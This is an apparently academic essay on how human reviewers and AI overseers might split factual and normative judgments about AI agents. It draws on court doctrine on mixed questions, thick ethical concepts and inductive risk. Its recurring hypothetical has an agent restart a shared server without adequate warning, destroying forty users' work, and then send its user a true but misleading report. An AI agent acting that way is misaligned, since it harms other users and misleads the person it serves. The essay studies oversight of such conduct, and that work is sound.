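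In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), a later case about veterans' benefits, Justice Clarence Thomas recalled why appeals courts review trial judges' conclusions about probable cause afresh. Standards such as probable cause "acquire content only through application", and police officers need consistent decisions so that they can tell beforehand whether a search is lawful. If every trial judge's conclusion stood, judges could disagree about whether the same search was lawful.

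Appeal judges review these cases more closely because the decisions mark the boundaries of a right, even though the judges are no better at working out what happened. This is an exception to the usual presumption that they should defer on fact-heavy questions. A restart that lost forty people a morning's work would hardly call for such review, but it might be warranted for an overseer that reads private messages and reports which users made threats, if the police or a court acted on its report. Reviewers would then have reason to examine even findings about what a user meant.

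### Legal work or factual work

*Lakeridge* arose from the 2011 bankruptcy of Lakeridge, a company with a single owner, MBP. Lakeridge owed U.S. Bank over $10 million and MBP another $2.76 million. The bank rejected Lakeridge's plan to reorganize. A court could still impose the plan, but only if another affected class of creditors agreed, and the agreement of an "insider", which MBP plainly was, did not count.

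Kathleen Bartlett, a member of the owner's board, therefore offered the $2.76 million claim to a retired surgeon, Robert Rabkin, for $5,000. Rabkin bought it and consented to the plan. He and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship, and the bank argued that this made him an insider too. Under the test the appeal court used, he could not be an insider if the sale was at arm's length, meaning that buyer and seller had dealt with each other as strangers would. The bankruptcy judge found that Rabkin had made a speculative investment after adequate research. The couple lived apart and kept separate finances, and the judge concluded that Rabkin was not an insider.

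All nine justices agreed that appeal courts should review this conclusion only for clear error. Under the general test in Kagan's opinion, the standard of review depends on whether answering the mixed question takes primarily legal or primarily factual work. When applying a broad standard requires a judge to develop principles that other courts can use, appeal courts should typically decide the question afresh. When the judge has to weigh evidence and assess witnesses to judge "multifarious, fleeting, special, narrow facts that utterly resist generalization", appeal courts should usually defer.

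Kagan called the question of whether two people dealt like strangers "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets". She checked this by asking how much legal work the question needed, and found "precious little". Courts had used the idea of an arm's-length deal for decades without needing to elaborate on it.

In such cases, appeal courts could still correct a judge who misunderstood the test or invented a new one, and could refine the test if bankruptcy courts needed more guidance to apply it consistently. But they could not overturn an ordinary application of the test just because they would have decided it differently.

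Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion but pointed out, with three colleagues, how much the standard of review depended on the test the Court had taken as given. If judges instead had to compare Rabkin with the insiders listed in the statute, such as an officer's relatives, the work might be more legal and the review less deferential. She also noted that Bartlett had approached only Rabkin and that there was no evidence they had negotiated the price.

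Sotomayor's point applies to rules for AI agents. If a rule requires an agent to warn users ten minutes before a restart, checking compliance is mostly factual work, which an overseer can do. A duty of "reasonable care" leaves much more for someone to work out. The people who write a rule therefore influence who will apply it, even if they don't mean to.

*Bufkin* tested how far Kagan's approach extends. Joshua Bufkin served briefly in the Air Force and later claimed disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). His wife had threatened suicide if he stayed in the military, and one doctor attributed his PTSD to the perceived danger to her life. Two other doctors concluded that he did not have it. A fourth thought he did but accepted that colleagues might disagree. By law, a veteran gets the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a claim is in "approximate balance".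 The Department of Veterans Affairs decided that the evidence on Bufkin's claim did not meet that standard.

The U.S. Supreme Court held, seven to two, that this was at least predominantly a factual judgment, so the reviewing court should look only for clear error. The agency had to weigh medical opinions and family letters about one man's symptoms, and the result would offer little guidance in other cases. Justice Thomas contrasted this with probable cause, a constitutional standard that depends on what a hypothetical reasonable person could have concluded. He thought courts naturally refine their answers to that kind of question over time.

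Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought "approximate balance" needed refining too. If two doctors support a veteran's claim and two oppose it, someone must decide whether equal numbers make a balance, and whether a doctor who examined the veteran, or a Nobel laureate who discovered the condition, should count for more than the others. Jackson also pointed out that Congress had amended the law after veterans' groups complained of too much deference.

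Her examples show that applying almost any standard involves some legal work, even when the standard sounds as simple as reading a scale. The majority did not really deny this. It allowed fresh review whenever a veteran argues that the agency misunderstood what "approximate balance" means, and deferred to the agency on weighing the evidence. This compromise is workable, but it depends on someone noticing when a dispute about how the evidence was weighed is really about what the standard means.

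### Threats that nobody disputed

If deference on mixed questions rests on the fact-finder's skill with evidence, it should be weakest when nobody disputes the facts. The facts were undisputed in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). Douglas Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman in El Salvador had been after him since 2016. The hitman had shot two of Urias-Orellana's half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. Urias-Orellana moved several times with his wife and child, but men kept finding and threatening him, and one assaulted him. The family fled to the United States in 2021 and later applied for asylum.

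The immigration judge believed Urias-Orellana but refused him asylum. Under the regional appeal court's precedent, a death threat counts as past persecution only if it is "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm". Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evidence of such harm. The judge also found too little basis for a fear of future persecution, because the family had lived safely for periods away from his hometown.

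On March 4, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must apply the deferential substantial-evidence standard to the whole determination, including the conclusion that these undisputed events were not persecution. Before the ruling, five regional appeals courts had deferred, while six had, at least officially, decided the legal part for themselves.

Jackson wrote the opinion a year after arguing for fresh review in *Bufkin*. The two positions are compatible, because her *Bufkin* dissent compared the competence of different courts only for cases where Congress has not set a standard. She thought Congress had set one for asylum cases, where immigration law makes an agency's "findings of fact" nearly conclusive. Jackson acknowledged that persecution involves more than facts, but the Court had deferred on the entire determination in a 1992 case, *INS v. Elias-Zacarias*, and Congress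 wrote a very similar standard into the statute in 1996. She added that immigration judges have to assess an applicant's credibility even when they end up believing the whole story.

The Court did not decide whether the "so menacing" test was correct, because the family had not challenged it. The government agreed that courts decide such purely legal questions afresh.

Six years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had seemed to lean the other way in *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020). The government had ordered two men to leave the country after drug crimes, and they wanted to reopen their cases long after the 90-day deadline. The immigration appeals board found that they had not pursued their rights with due diligence. Because of their convictions, federal courts could hear only "constitutional claims or questions of law". The Court held, by seven votes to two, that "questions of law" here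 included applying the diligence standard to undisputed facts. Thomas objected in dissent that judges had treated mixed questions as a separate category for over a century.

Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion relied partly on a long-standing presumption that courts can review what agencies do. He also warned that if courts could review only the board's statement of the law, the board could recite the right standard and then apply it in a way that contradicted settled law, and no court could correct it.

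Jackson reconciled the two rulings by explaining that the 2020 decision interpreted a provision on whether courts may hear a case at all, whereas the 2026 decision interpreted one on the standard of review, or how closely courts may look. The U.S. Supreme Court had already combined the two ideas in *Wilkinson v. Garland* in 2024, holding that courts could review whether a family's hardship was "exceptional and extremely unusual". But review of such a "primarily factual" mixed question is deferential, according to the opinion as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Wilkinson v. Garland*.

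Applying a legal standard to agreed facts counts as a question of "law" when a court decides whether it can review a case, but the same kind of task can receive the deference due to "fact" once the court is reviewing it. The statute can consistently be read this way, though it is an odd way to describe the question.

Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access to Judicial Review*, argues that the Court misused its 1992 precedent, *Elias-Zacarias*. That case concerned why guerrillas had tried to recruit a man, and a persecutor's motive is a question of fact. Whether someone's treatment was bad enough to count as persecution is a separate element of an asylum claim, which six appeal courts had treated as a mixed question of law and fact. Valdez also objects that the ruling weakens an already limited check on immigration judges, whose asylum decisions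 can mean life or death, at a time of growing caseloads and politically motivated firings.

The criticism of the precedent has some force. As in *Pullman-Standard*, a motive can be a plain fact, while the severity of a threat has to be judged against a standard. Jackson's answer was that the Court had deferred on the whole determination in 1992 and that lower courts overwhelmingly read the opinion that way at the time. But Valdez goes too far in reporting that the Court found the question "strictly factual", since the Court called it mixed and required deference anyway. That is more troubling for dividing facts from norms, because the deference then openly covers a judgment about how much a person must endure. Two immigration judges could hear the same undisputed story and reach opposite conclusions, and an appeal court might have to uphold both.

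### Canada's way of extracting the legal part

Canadian appeal courts try to recover some control over mixed questions by looking for legal errors within them. In *Canada v. Southam* (1997), a competition case about newspapers near Vancouver, the Supreme Court of Canada gave an example. Suppose the law requires a tribunal to consider A, B, C and D, and the tribunal considers only A, B and C. The tribunal has in effect applied a different test, one without D, although it may seem to have applied the right test badly. An appeal court can correct that as an error of law.

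*Housen v. Nikolaisen* (2002) applied this idea to negligence. A driver who had been drinking failed to take a curve on a rural Saskatchewan road, and his passenger was left quadriplegic. The trial judge held the municipality partly responsible because it had not put up a warning sign. An appeal court overturned that finding, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored it by five votes to four. The majority held that a trial judge's application of the negligence standard should stand unless it contains an obvious error that affected the result. If an appeal court can separate out an error of principle, such as using the wrong test or leaving out a required element, it corrects that error without deference.

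The dissenters thought the trial judge had made such an error by not properly asking whether the curve endangered a driver taking ordinary care. The majority thought the judge had considered this. So the method works better when a required element is clearly missing than when judges disagree about what someone else's reasoning contains.

Human reviewers of AI overseers could use the same method with little effort. If the policy on restarts requires the overseer to consider whether users had unsaved work, and its report doesn't mention this, a reviewer can send the report back without reading the log. But an overseer could mention unsaved work and still give it no weight. To catch that, reviewers would have to compare many reports, or change this one detail in a staged incident and see whether the verdict changes.

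### The restart as an ordinary case and as a first case

The result of Kagan's test for "reasonable care" depends on what people have already decided. Suppose that after hundreds of restarts, a company's staff have worked out that the duty requires an agent to warn other users and give them time to save their work, unless waiting would do more damage than the restart. An agent then sends a warning and waits six minutes before restarting because a disk is filling up.

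Whether six minutes was enough depends on how fast the disk was filling, what the forty users were running and whether the warning appeared on their screens. The answer will help little in judging the next restart. Because the question is mainly factual, a reviewer following *Lakeridge* would usually let the overseer's verdict stand, including on whether the agent was careful. The George Washington Law Review's commentary *U.S. Bank National Assn v. Village at Lakeridge* supports the comparison, suggesting that the arm's-length question resembles asking whether someone's undisputed conduct was negligent, although a jury decides most negligence cases.

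Now suppose that no agent at the company has restarted a shared server before, and that the only guidance is the phrase "reasonable care". The agent read the notice and restarted the server forty seconds later. Someone has to decide whether an agent that knows about other users must warn them, and whether it may ever put its own task ahead of theirs. These questions are mainly legal, and the answers will apply to every later restart. A human should decide the questions afresh, however thorough the overseer's report is. Once the human has explained the decision, later cases become more routine.

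Thomas suggested in *Bufkin*, however, that courts refine any standard that asks what a hypothetical reasonable person would do. If so, "reasonable care" might need fresh review even in the six-minute case. But his example was a constitutional standard, which already carried a strong presumption of fresh review. Kagan also noted that a long history of appellate practice can settle who decides, and courts have long left ordinary negligence to juries. *Lakeridge* therefore probably favors deference in the six-minute case without guaranteeing it.

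Someone also has to sort the routine cases from the new ones. In court, the reviewing judges do this themselves. In Schneier's model, the machine refers hard cases to people, so if it misclassified a new case as routine, it would decide the case without any person seeing it. People could reduce this risk by checking a sample of the cases the machine classifies as routine.

Even when questions are correctly sorted between AI and humans, a single overseer model can repeat a questionable judgment as widely as a factual error. Courts defer on routine applications partly because each one has little effect on the next. But if one model clears ten thousand agents that waited six minutes, developers will learn that six minutes is enough, although no human chose that number. Kagan let appeal courts step in when a standard needs refining to keep decisions uniform. AI overseers might already be uniform,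 in which case a human reviewer would need to step in because they had all settled on the wrong answer.

### What remains of premise 1

Premise 1 is that factual and normative questions can be separated. The cases support this for much of a decision. The judges in *Miller v. Fenton* could distinguish what the detective did from what the Constitution allows, and the justices in *Urias-Orellana* could treat the choice of test as a separate legal question. An AI overseer and a human could divide those parts of an investigation in the same way.

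Separating facts from norms leaves open who applies the standard to the facts. Courts decide this by asking who is better placed to decide, whether a statute has already settled the matter, and whether the answer will guide other cases. A heavily normative question can still go to the fact-finder on all of these grounds. For example, how frightening a death threat must be before a country offers refuge is a moral question as much as a legal one, but American appeal courts now largely let the immigration authorities apply the standard.

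Following the courts' example would therefore give AI overseers a good deal of normative work. Schneier and Caputo would accept this for routine cases under clear criteria. But it changes what premise 3 can mean, since humans would write the standards and decide the first cases while machines made most of the judgments that affect particular people. Courts can comfortably leave such judgments to the fact-finder partly because the fact-finder is a human official, or a jury of citizens, with legal authority to make them. An appeal court that defers to an immigration judge still leaves the normative decision with a person, whereas a reviewer who deferred to an AI overseer for the same reasons would not.

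## Whether fact and norm can be told apart

Courts give mixed questions to whoever is better placed to answer them. Some legal scholars think the same is true of every question that courts call "law" or "fact". If they are right, nobody can work out who should decide a question by asking whether it is one of law or fact, and premise 1 is much less useful.

### "Law" and "fact" as labels for who decides

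In *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2017, first published in 2003), Pardo and Allen reject three possible differences between questions of law and questions of fact.

Law and fact do not differ ontologically, as kinds of thing, because whether a legislature passed a statute is as much a fact about the world as the time of a restart. They do not differ epistemologically either, because people learn about both in much the same way. A judge who works out what a statute means collects evidence, such as its wording and earlier rulings, and draws a conclusion that may be mistaken, much as an investigator does with a log. Nor is the difference analytical, because understanding the two concepts is not enough to sort questions between them. Judges who understand both still disagree about where many questions belong.

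Pardo and Allen conclude that the labels "law" and "fact" allocate authority for practical reasons. The allocation depends on the relationship between judge and jury, the conventional meanings of the two terms, and whether a matter is of general importance or highly specific and local.

Kirgis replied in *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law* (2004) that this view may be right as general legal theory but fails to explain why judges use the words "fact" and "law" so consistently. Kirgis argues that, in practice, judges label a question by the kind of inference it needs. They treat a question as one of fact if it has survived the court's initial screening and calls for an inductive inference about the events in dispute, reasoning from evidence to a probable conclusion about what happened. They treat all other questions as law.

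Someone writing instructions for an AI overseer could use this test to separate the factual question of whether the agent read the notice from the normative question of what reasonable care requires. The test is less helpful on the mixed question of whether the restart was careless, because answering it requires both an inference about what happened and a judgment about whether the agent took reasonable care.

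Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, objects that the practical account adds no understanding. If "question of fact" just means a question the jury is best placed to decide, calling something a question of fact cannot explain why the jury should decide it. Sevelin prefers to distinguish legal from non-legal facts, an idea Allen and Pardo had suggested in passing. Both kinds are facts, but courts attach different consequences to them.

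The idea transfers quite well to AI oversight. An AI overseer can read a company's policy to find out whether it forbids restarts during working hours. The question is about a rule, but what the policy says is a fact of the "legal" kind. People would still have reason to check the overseer's reading of the policy more closely than its reading of a single log entry, as appeal courts do with statutes.

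The choice of definition can also shift power between institutions. Proctor, in *Law and Fact in Administration* (2026), describes a formalist approach that limits "law" to rules a decision-maker can derive from an authoritative source other than their own will. The judgment involved in applying a rule then counts as fact, and Proctor sees good evidence that it traditionally belonged to juries. A functionalist approach counts some of that judgment as law, depending on considerations such as institutional competence. So two companies could both adopt "facts for the machine, norms for people" and divide the work differently. The AI overseer would decide whether the restart was careless under the formalist definition, while a person might decide it under the functionalist one.

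Nunn (2021), in *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice*, also thinks courts usually choose who should decide an issue and then label it legal or factual to match. On this account, they choose the label because the decision would lack legitimacy unless a particular person or body made it. Nunn worries that the traditional labels let institutions accumulate power and would rather have courts allocate authority openly.

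A designer of AI oversight can accept most of this and still find the distinction useful. Kirgis's test picks out the questions that evidence about an incident could settle, and an AI overseer might answer those well. But calling a question factual isn't enough reason to give it to a machine, because people still need grounds for deferring to the machine's answers.

The legal argument is also limited because Pardo and Allen compare facts with law as it is, whereas the split asks humans to decide what agents ought to do. The overseer can look up a bad policy as easily as a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, philosophers have long defended a gap between "is" and "ought", often citing David Hume. On this view, purely non-evaluative premises can't support an evaluative conclusion. The log may show that the agent restarted the server forty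 seconds after reading the notice, but concluding that it should have waited requires a premise about what agents owe to other users. This gap is good support for premise 1, provided that people can state the facts without evaluating them.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Forty people lost work" describes what happened, and "the agent acted wrongly" evaluates it. "The agent was reckless" seems to do both. Philosophers call "reckless", "cruel" and "deceptive" thick terms, a label from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams described thick concepts as "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on how things are, and also as "action-guiding", because they often give someone a reason to act. Thin terms such as "wrong" and "good" describe much less. Many kinds of act are bad, but an act is selfish only if it puts the agent's own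 interests ahead of other people's.

Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue against a sharp dichotomy between facts and values. On this view, "cruel" both describes and evaluates, and nobody can separate the description from the evaluation. An AI overseer that reported cruelty or recklessness would then be making a normative judgment, even if its report looked purely factual.

Philippa Foot had already used the word "rude" in 1958 to attack the gap between "is" and "ought". She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offense by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and that calling something rude condemns it. An evaluation would then follow from a plain description.

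The common reply to Foot, modeled on one by R. M. Hare, uses "lewd" as the example instead of "rude". A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it. At most, that person has to accept that it is lewd in some neutral sense, and the same should hold for "rude". This may not refute Foot's argument, since refusing to call an act lewd doesn't prove that it isn't lewd, just as refusing to call a dried plum a prune doesn't prove that it isn't one.

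John McDowell gave a different argument that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept cannot be separated. If a neutral description fitted exactly the acts a community calls lewd, an outsider could learn it and apply "lewd" correctly to new cases without understanding why the community disapproves of them. McDowell thought an outsider with no grasp of the community's values would fail, and concluded that no such description exists.

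Philosophers who think thick concepts have separable parts can accept this and explain it differently. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyze "courageous" roughly as meaning that an act is good, that it involves accepting harm or the risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and that this property makes any act that has it good. The evaluation and the description are separate in this analysis, but an outsider would still misapply the word, because recognizing courage requires knowing which goals are worth the risk. Elstein and Hurka call this judgment about goals an embedded evaluation because it is part of the description.

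Even if the separabilists are right, the overseer's job may remain partly normative. To answer "was the agent reckless?" on purely factual grounds, the overseer would need a neutral description that fits all reckless acts and no others, and both sides of the debate can deny that such a description exists.

### Testing "the agent misled the user"

Suppose after the restart the agent writes to its own user, "The server restarted successfully and all services are running." The message is true, but the user concludes from it that nobody else was affected, when forty people have just lost work. The AI overseer reports that the agent misled the user.

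A separabilist might have the overseer establish that the message led the user to believe something false, and have a human judge whether this was bad. But that description covers too much, because any short message leaves things out and readers often fill the gaps wrongly. If the user had also come to believe that the restart took ten seconds when it took twenty, few people would accuse the agent of misleading anyone. The lost work is different because the user was entitled to be told about it.

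That claim is an embedded evaluation of the kind Elstein and Hurka describe. The overseer can't tell which omissions count until someone decides what information an agent owes its user. Requiring that the agent intended the false belief wouldn't remove the difficulty, because people can also mislead each other through carelessness.

Any written list of these duties will probably miss some cases, as someone who thinks fact and norm are inseparable would expect. If a company required its agents to report when they interrupt other users, an agent's message could comply and still hide that a backup was deleted. But oversight can work with an imperfect list. The overseer can use the message and the log to answer "Did the message mention that other users were disconnected?", which is a narrower question than "Did it mislead?" Humans would then have to judge the messages that satisfied the list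 but still seemed deceptive.

"Misled" may also be less evaluative than "cruel". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says that making fun of an insecure person is cruel but not bad in any way for being cruel. This sounds contradictory, which suggests that evaluation is part of what "cruel" means. "The agent misled the user, and there was nothing bad about that" sounds strange in the server case but would sound natural if the user had asked the agent to bluff at cards. Frank Jackson has suggested that it may be vague whether "honest" is purely descriptive or partly evaluative, and the same could be true of "misled".

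Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about such sentences. Willemsen and Reuter describe *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts* as the first empirical study of whether ordinary speakers can separate the two components.

A language model is not much like McDowell's outsider, because it learned "misled" from people who used the word to criticize one another. It may well apply the word to new cases as they would, but it would then reproduce their evaluations along with their descriptions. A reviewer who wanted only the facts would do better to ask what the message left out and what the user then believed.

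The wording of a question can assume a norm even when the answer is no. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" are reluctant to say that someone is chaste, to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. All three uses of the word seem to imply approval of that morality. Similarly, asking an AI overseer whether an agent was "disloyal" to its user assumes that agents owe their users loyalty. Answering "no" leaves that assumption in place, so the people who write the overseer's questions have already made a normative choice.

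### How sure an overseer must be

Removing the thick terms does not make a report free of values. "The agent read the notice" contains no evaluation, but the evidence for it is seldom conclusive, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) turned this into a general argument about science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how improbable an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan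 Project scientists went ahead with the first atomic bomb.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In simple cases, the harms of the two possible mistakes determine the required level of confidence. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the agent read the notice. Let *F* be the harm of finding that it read the notice when it didn't, and *M* the harm of failing to find that it did when it did. Correct answers cause no harm.

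If the AI overseer finds that the agent read the notice, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it declines to make the finding, it is wrong with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *pM*. The finding is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5.

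Suppose the log makes it 70% likely that the agent read the notice. The company would withdraw the agent from service if the overseer found that it had, and its managers consider a false finding four times as bad as a miss. The overseer should then report that the evidence does not establish that the agent read the notice. Now suppose the finding would only lead engineers to make such notices more prominent, so a false finding would be no worse than a miss. The overseer should then report that the agent read the notice, even though the log is the same.

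Under the split, humans set *F* and *M*. A designer who never asks about them still builds in some threshold, perhaps just the level of confidence at which the model happens to start writing "the agent read the notice". Rudner similarly argued that scientists cannot become more objective by making these value decisions unconsciously or haphazardly.

### Leaving acceptance to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments. He concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and let other people decide what to do.

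Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, at least one of them may get the wrong advice. Choosing the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist instead reports one probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

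Another example is a skater who thinks the ice on a lake has a 0.8 probability of holding. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the formula above gives a threshold of 0.5, so the rational choice is to skate. A second skater could use the same estimate of the ice but think a soaking four times as bad as the skating is good. That skater's threshold would be 0.8, leaving no reason to prefer either choice.

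This would suit an AI overseer well. It could report a 70% probability that the agent read the notice, and the managers and engineers could each decide what to do about it. The Scientist AI proposal already separates an estimate of harm from a limit that people set. Developers can also check the overseer's probabilities on staged incidents, where about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% should be true.

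Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who announces that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the first has probability *p*, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he called Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. He also admitted that the view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and does not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to each.

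Rudner's objection seems less damaging for a machine. A program can output a probability of 0.7 without deciding that this figure is certain enough to assert, and the reviewer can use its past results to judge how far to trust it. The number of findings is a more serious difficulty in practice. A report on one restart might depend on several hundred small findings, such as which process wrote a line or whether two clocks agreed. No human could choose a threshold for each, so the overseer would have to treat most of them as settled.

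Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics of Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of Steele's case is about the form in which scientists must report their results. For example, if an overseer's report form offers only "likely", "unlikely" and "unclear", someone must decide whether a probability of 0.7 counts as likely. An overseer that reports numbers avoids that decision, although its readers may then round the numbers themselves.

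### Choices that come before the probability

A probability also depends on how the investigator collected and classified the evidence. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists take risks of error long before they accept or reject anything, and that the people who later use the results never learn about many of those risks. Jeffrey's division of labor cannot address the risks that go unreported.

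Douglas's main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They had given rats dioxin for two years and looked for liver tumors in the females. An expert re-examined the slides in 1980 for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, and a panel of seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three evaluations produced different tumor counts. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some of the abnormalities, so they voted, and their published account described four votes out of seven as a consensus.

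A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which may lead to weak regulation and harm the public, while one who counts them all as malignant may burden industry with unnecessary rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce this problem, but the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed obvious signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups. After the 1990 evaluation, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

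The AI overseer also has to decide borderline cases, such as a log entry that may or may not mean that the software around the agent cut the notice short. It might put the probability that the agent read the notice at 0.7 if it treats such entries as cuts, and at 0.85 if it treats them as complete. The managers' threshold is 0.8, so what happens to the agent would depend on a choice that the managers never see.

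A principled decision about when to stop looking also requires a judgment of how bad each kind of error is. With *p* at 0.7 and a false accusation four times as bad as a miss, the best choice is to make no finding, with an expected loss of 0.7*M*. If the backup log would settle the question, recovering it is worth any effort less than 0.7*M*. If a miss is as bad as ten hours of lost work, the overseer should spend up to seven hours on the search, so a six-hour recovery is worthwhile. If a miss is only as bad as five hours of lost work, the limit is three and a half hours and the overseer should stop.

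People could give the overseer these values in advance and let it do the calculation. Deciding what to look for is harder to reduce to a number. If the overseer's instructions mention only users who were logged in, it may never check whether the restart destroyed a computation someone left running overnight. Rudner knew that choosing a research problem involves values but thought this a weak argument against value-free science, because its defenders can reply that the choice comes before the science begins. Defenders of the split can similarly reply that humans should choose the questions. That works for questions people think of beforehand, but a good investigator also notices unexpected things and has to decide which deserve attention.

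On Douglas's account, values hardly matter to a finding when the chance of error is negligible, or when a mistake would have no effect outside the research. Values also cannot count as evidence, so wanting a hypothesis to be true is never a reason to believe it. The time of the restart can safely be left to the machine, because the log records it and nobody has to weigh one mistake against another. When a finding depends on borderline evidence, the overseer could report its answer under each reasonable classification. A reviewer who saw both 0.7 and 0.85 would know that the decision about the agent depended on how to read a few ambiguous lines, and could decide which mistake to risk.

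## Whether factual answers plus a rule reproduce human judgment

A company might write its restart policy as a checklist to avoid words like "careless". An agent breaks the policy if it restarts a shared server while other people are logged in, gives them no warning, or destroys unsaved work. The AI overseer answers three factual questions, and anyone can determine the verdict from the answers. In theory, a person who saw the whole incident and applied the same policy should reach the same verdict.

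Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested that assumption on people and found that the two procedures often disagree.

### Dress codes, school meals, dogs and comments

The researchers invented four rules, each with three conditions, and meeting any one condition violated the rule. They avoided conditions that depend on someone's intentions or need expert knowledge, and they left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code.

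| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it... | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | shows a lot of skin, carries text or images, or includes short shorts or a short skirt | about 10 points |
| School meals | is high in sugar, contains a lot of fried food, or lacks a full serving of fruit and vegetables | about 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking | about 20 points |
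| Online comments | is negative about race, religion or similar traits, threatens someone, or uses obscene language | about 10 points |

For each setting, the researchers gathered 2,000 photos or comments and recruited participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Twenty people answered only three factual questions about each item, such as whether the dog was large, and never saw the rule. If someone answered yes to any of the three, the researchers counted a violation. Another twenty people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which conditions justified their answer.

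The gap in the table is the average absolute difference between the two groups in the share of people whose answers implied a violation. The factual group was usually harsher. On average, its share was higher in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments.

In item-by-item tests, the groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among contentious meals, where at least 20% of the factual group's answers disagreed with the rest, they differed significantly on 63%. The 3.5% alone is weak evidence of a difference on comments, because a test at the usual 5% level can flag that many items by chance, but the average gap for comments was statistically significant. The tests may have missed some differences on meals, since comparing twenty people with twenty others detects only large differences.

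The researchers also chose items in which at least one condition arguably held. An ordinary week of school lunches would probably cause fewer disputes.

### Does the arithmetic explain the gap?

Counting any one of three conditions as a violation could make the factual group look harsh even if nobody judged anything differently. Suppose people have a 10% chance of wrongly answering yes to each question, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong yes is then

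1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

A person who gives a single overall verdict with the same 10% chance of error would report a false violation only 10% of the time. With twenty conditions instead of three, the checklist would produce a false violation 88% of the time.

The answers on single conditions count against this explanation. Errors can't add up within one condition, yet the factual group reported 11 of the 12 conditions more often than the people applying the rule did. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the people applying the rule marked the conditions after giving a verdict. Someone who has just decided that a dog doesn't break a rule against large dogs can hardly then mark it as large. But when the researchers asked about the conditions first, on a sample of items, the verdicts didn't change significantly. Accumulated errors may therefore widen the gap, but they probably don't produce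 all of it. A rule with only one condition would have tested this more cleanly.

Adding up the answers to separate checks is still a danger for anyone who gives an AI a checklist. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), AI judges decided whether reports were good enough. With four machine-written checks they passed only 20.8% of the correct reports, and with eight they passed 2.1%. With six handwritten checks they passed 95.8% of the correct reports and caught every flaw. The result barely changed when the judge read those six checks as one paragraph and gave an overall answer, so the choice of checks mattered much more than adding up the answers. Without a list, every judge passed every correct report, but one of them also passed every report that had missed a finding.

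Other comparisons don't consistently favor either method. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell which answers a reference text supported. Judging whole answers was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than judging them piece by piece on one dataset, but piece-by-piece judging did at least as well on another. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) suggests that how the pieces are combined matters. For example, a plain count of yes answers ignores that some parts of a standard matter more than others.

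### Benefit of the doubt

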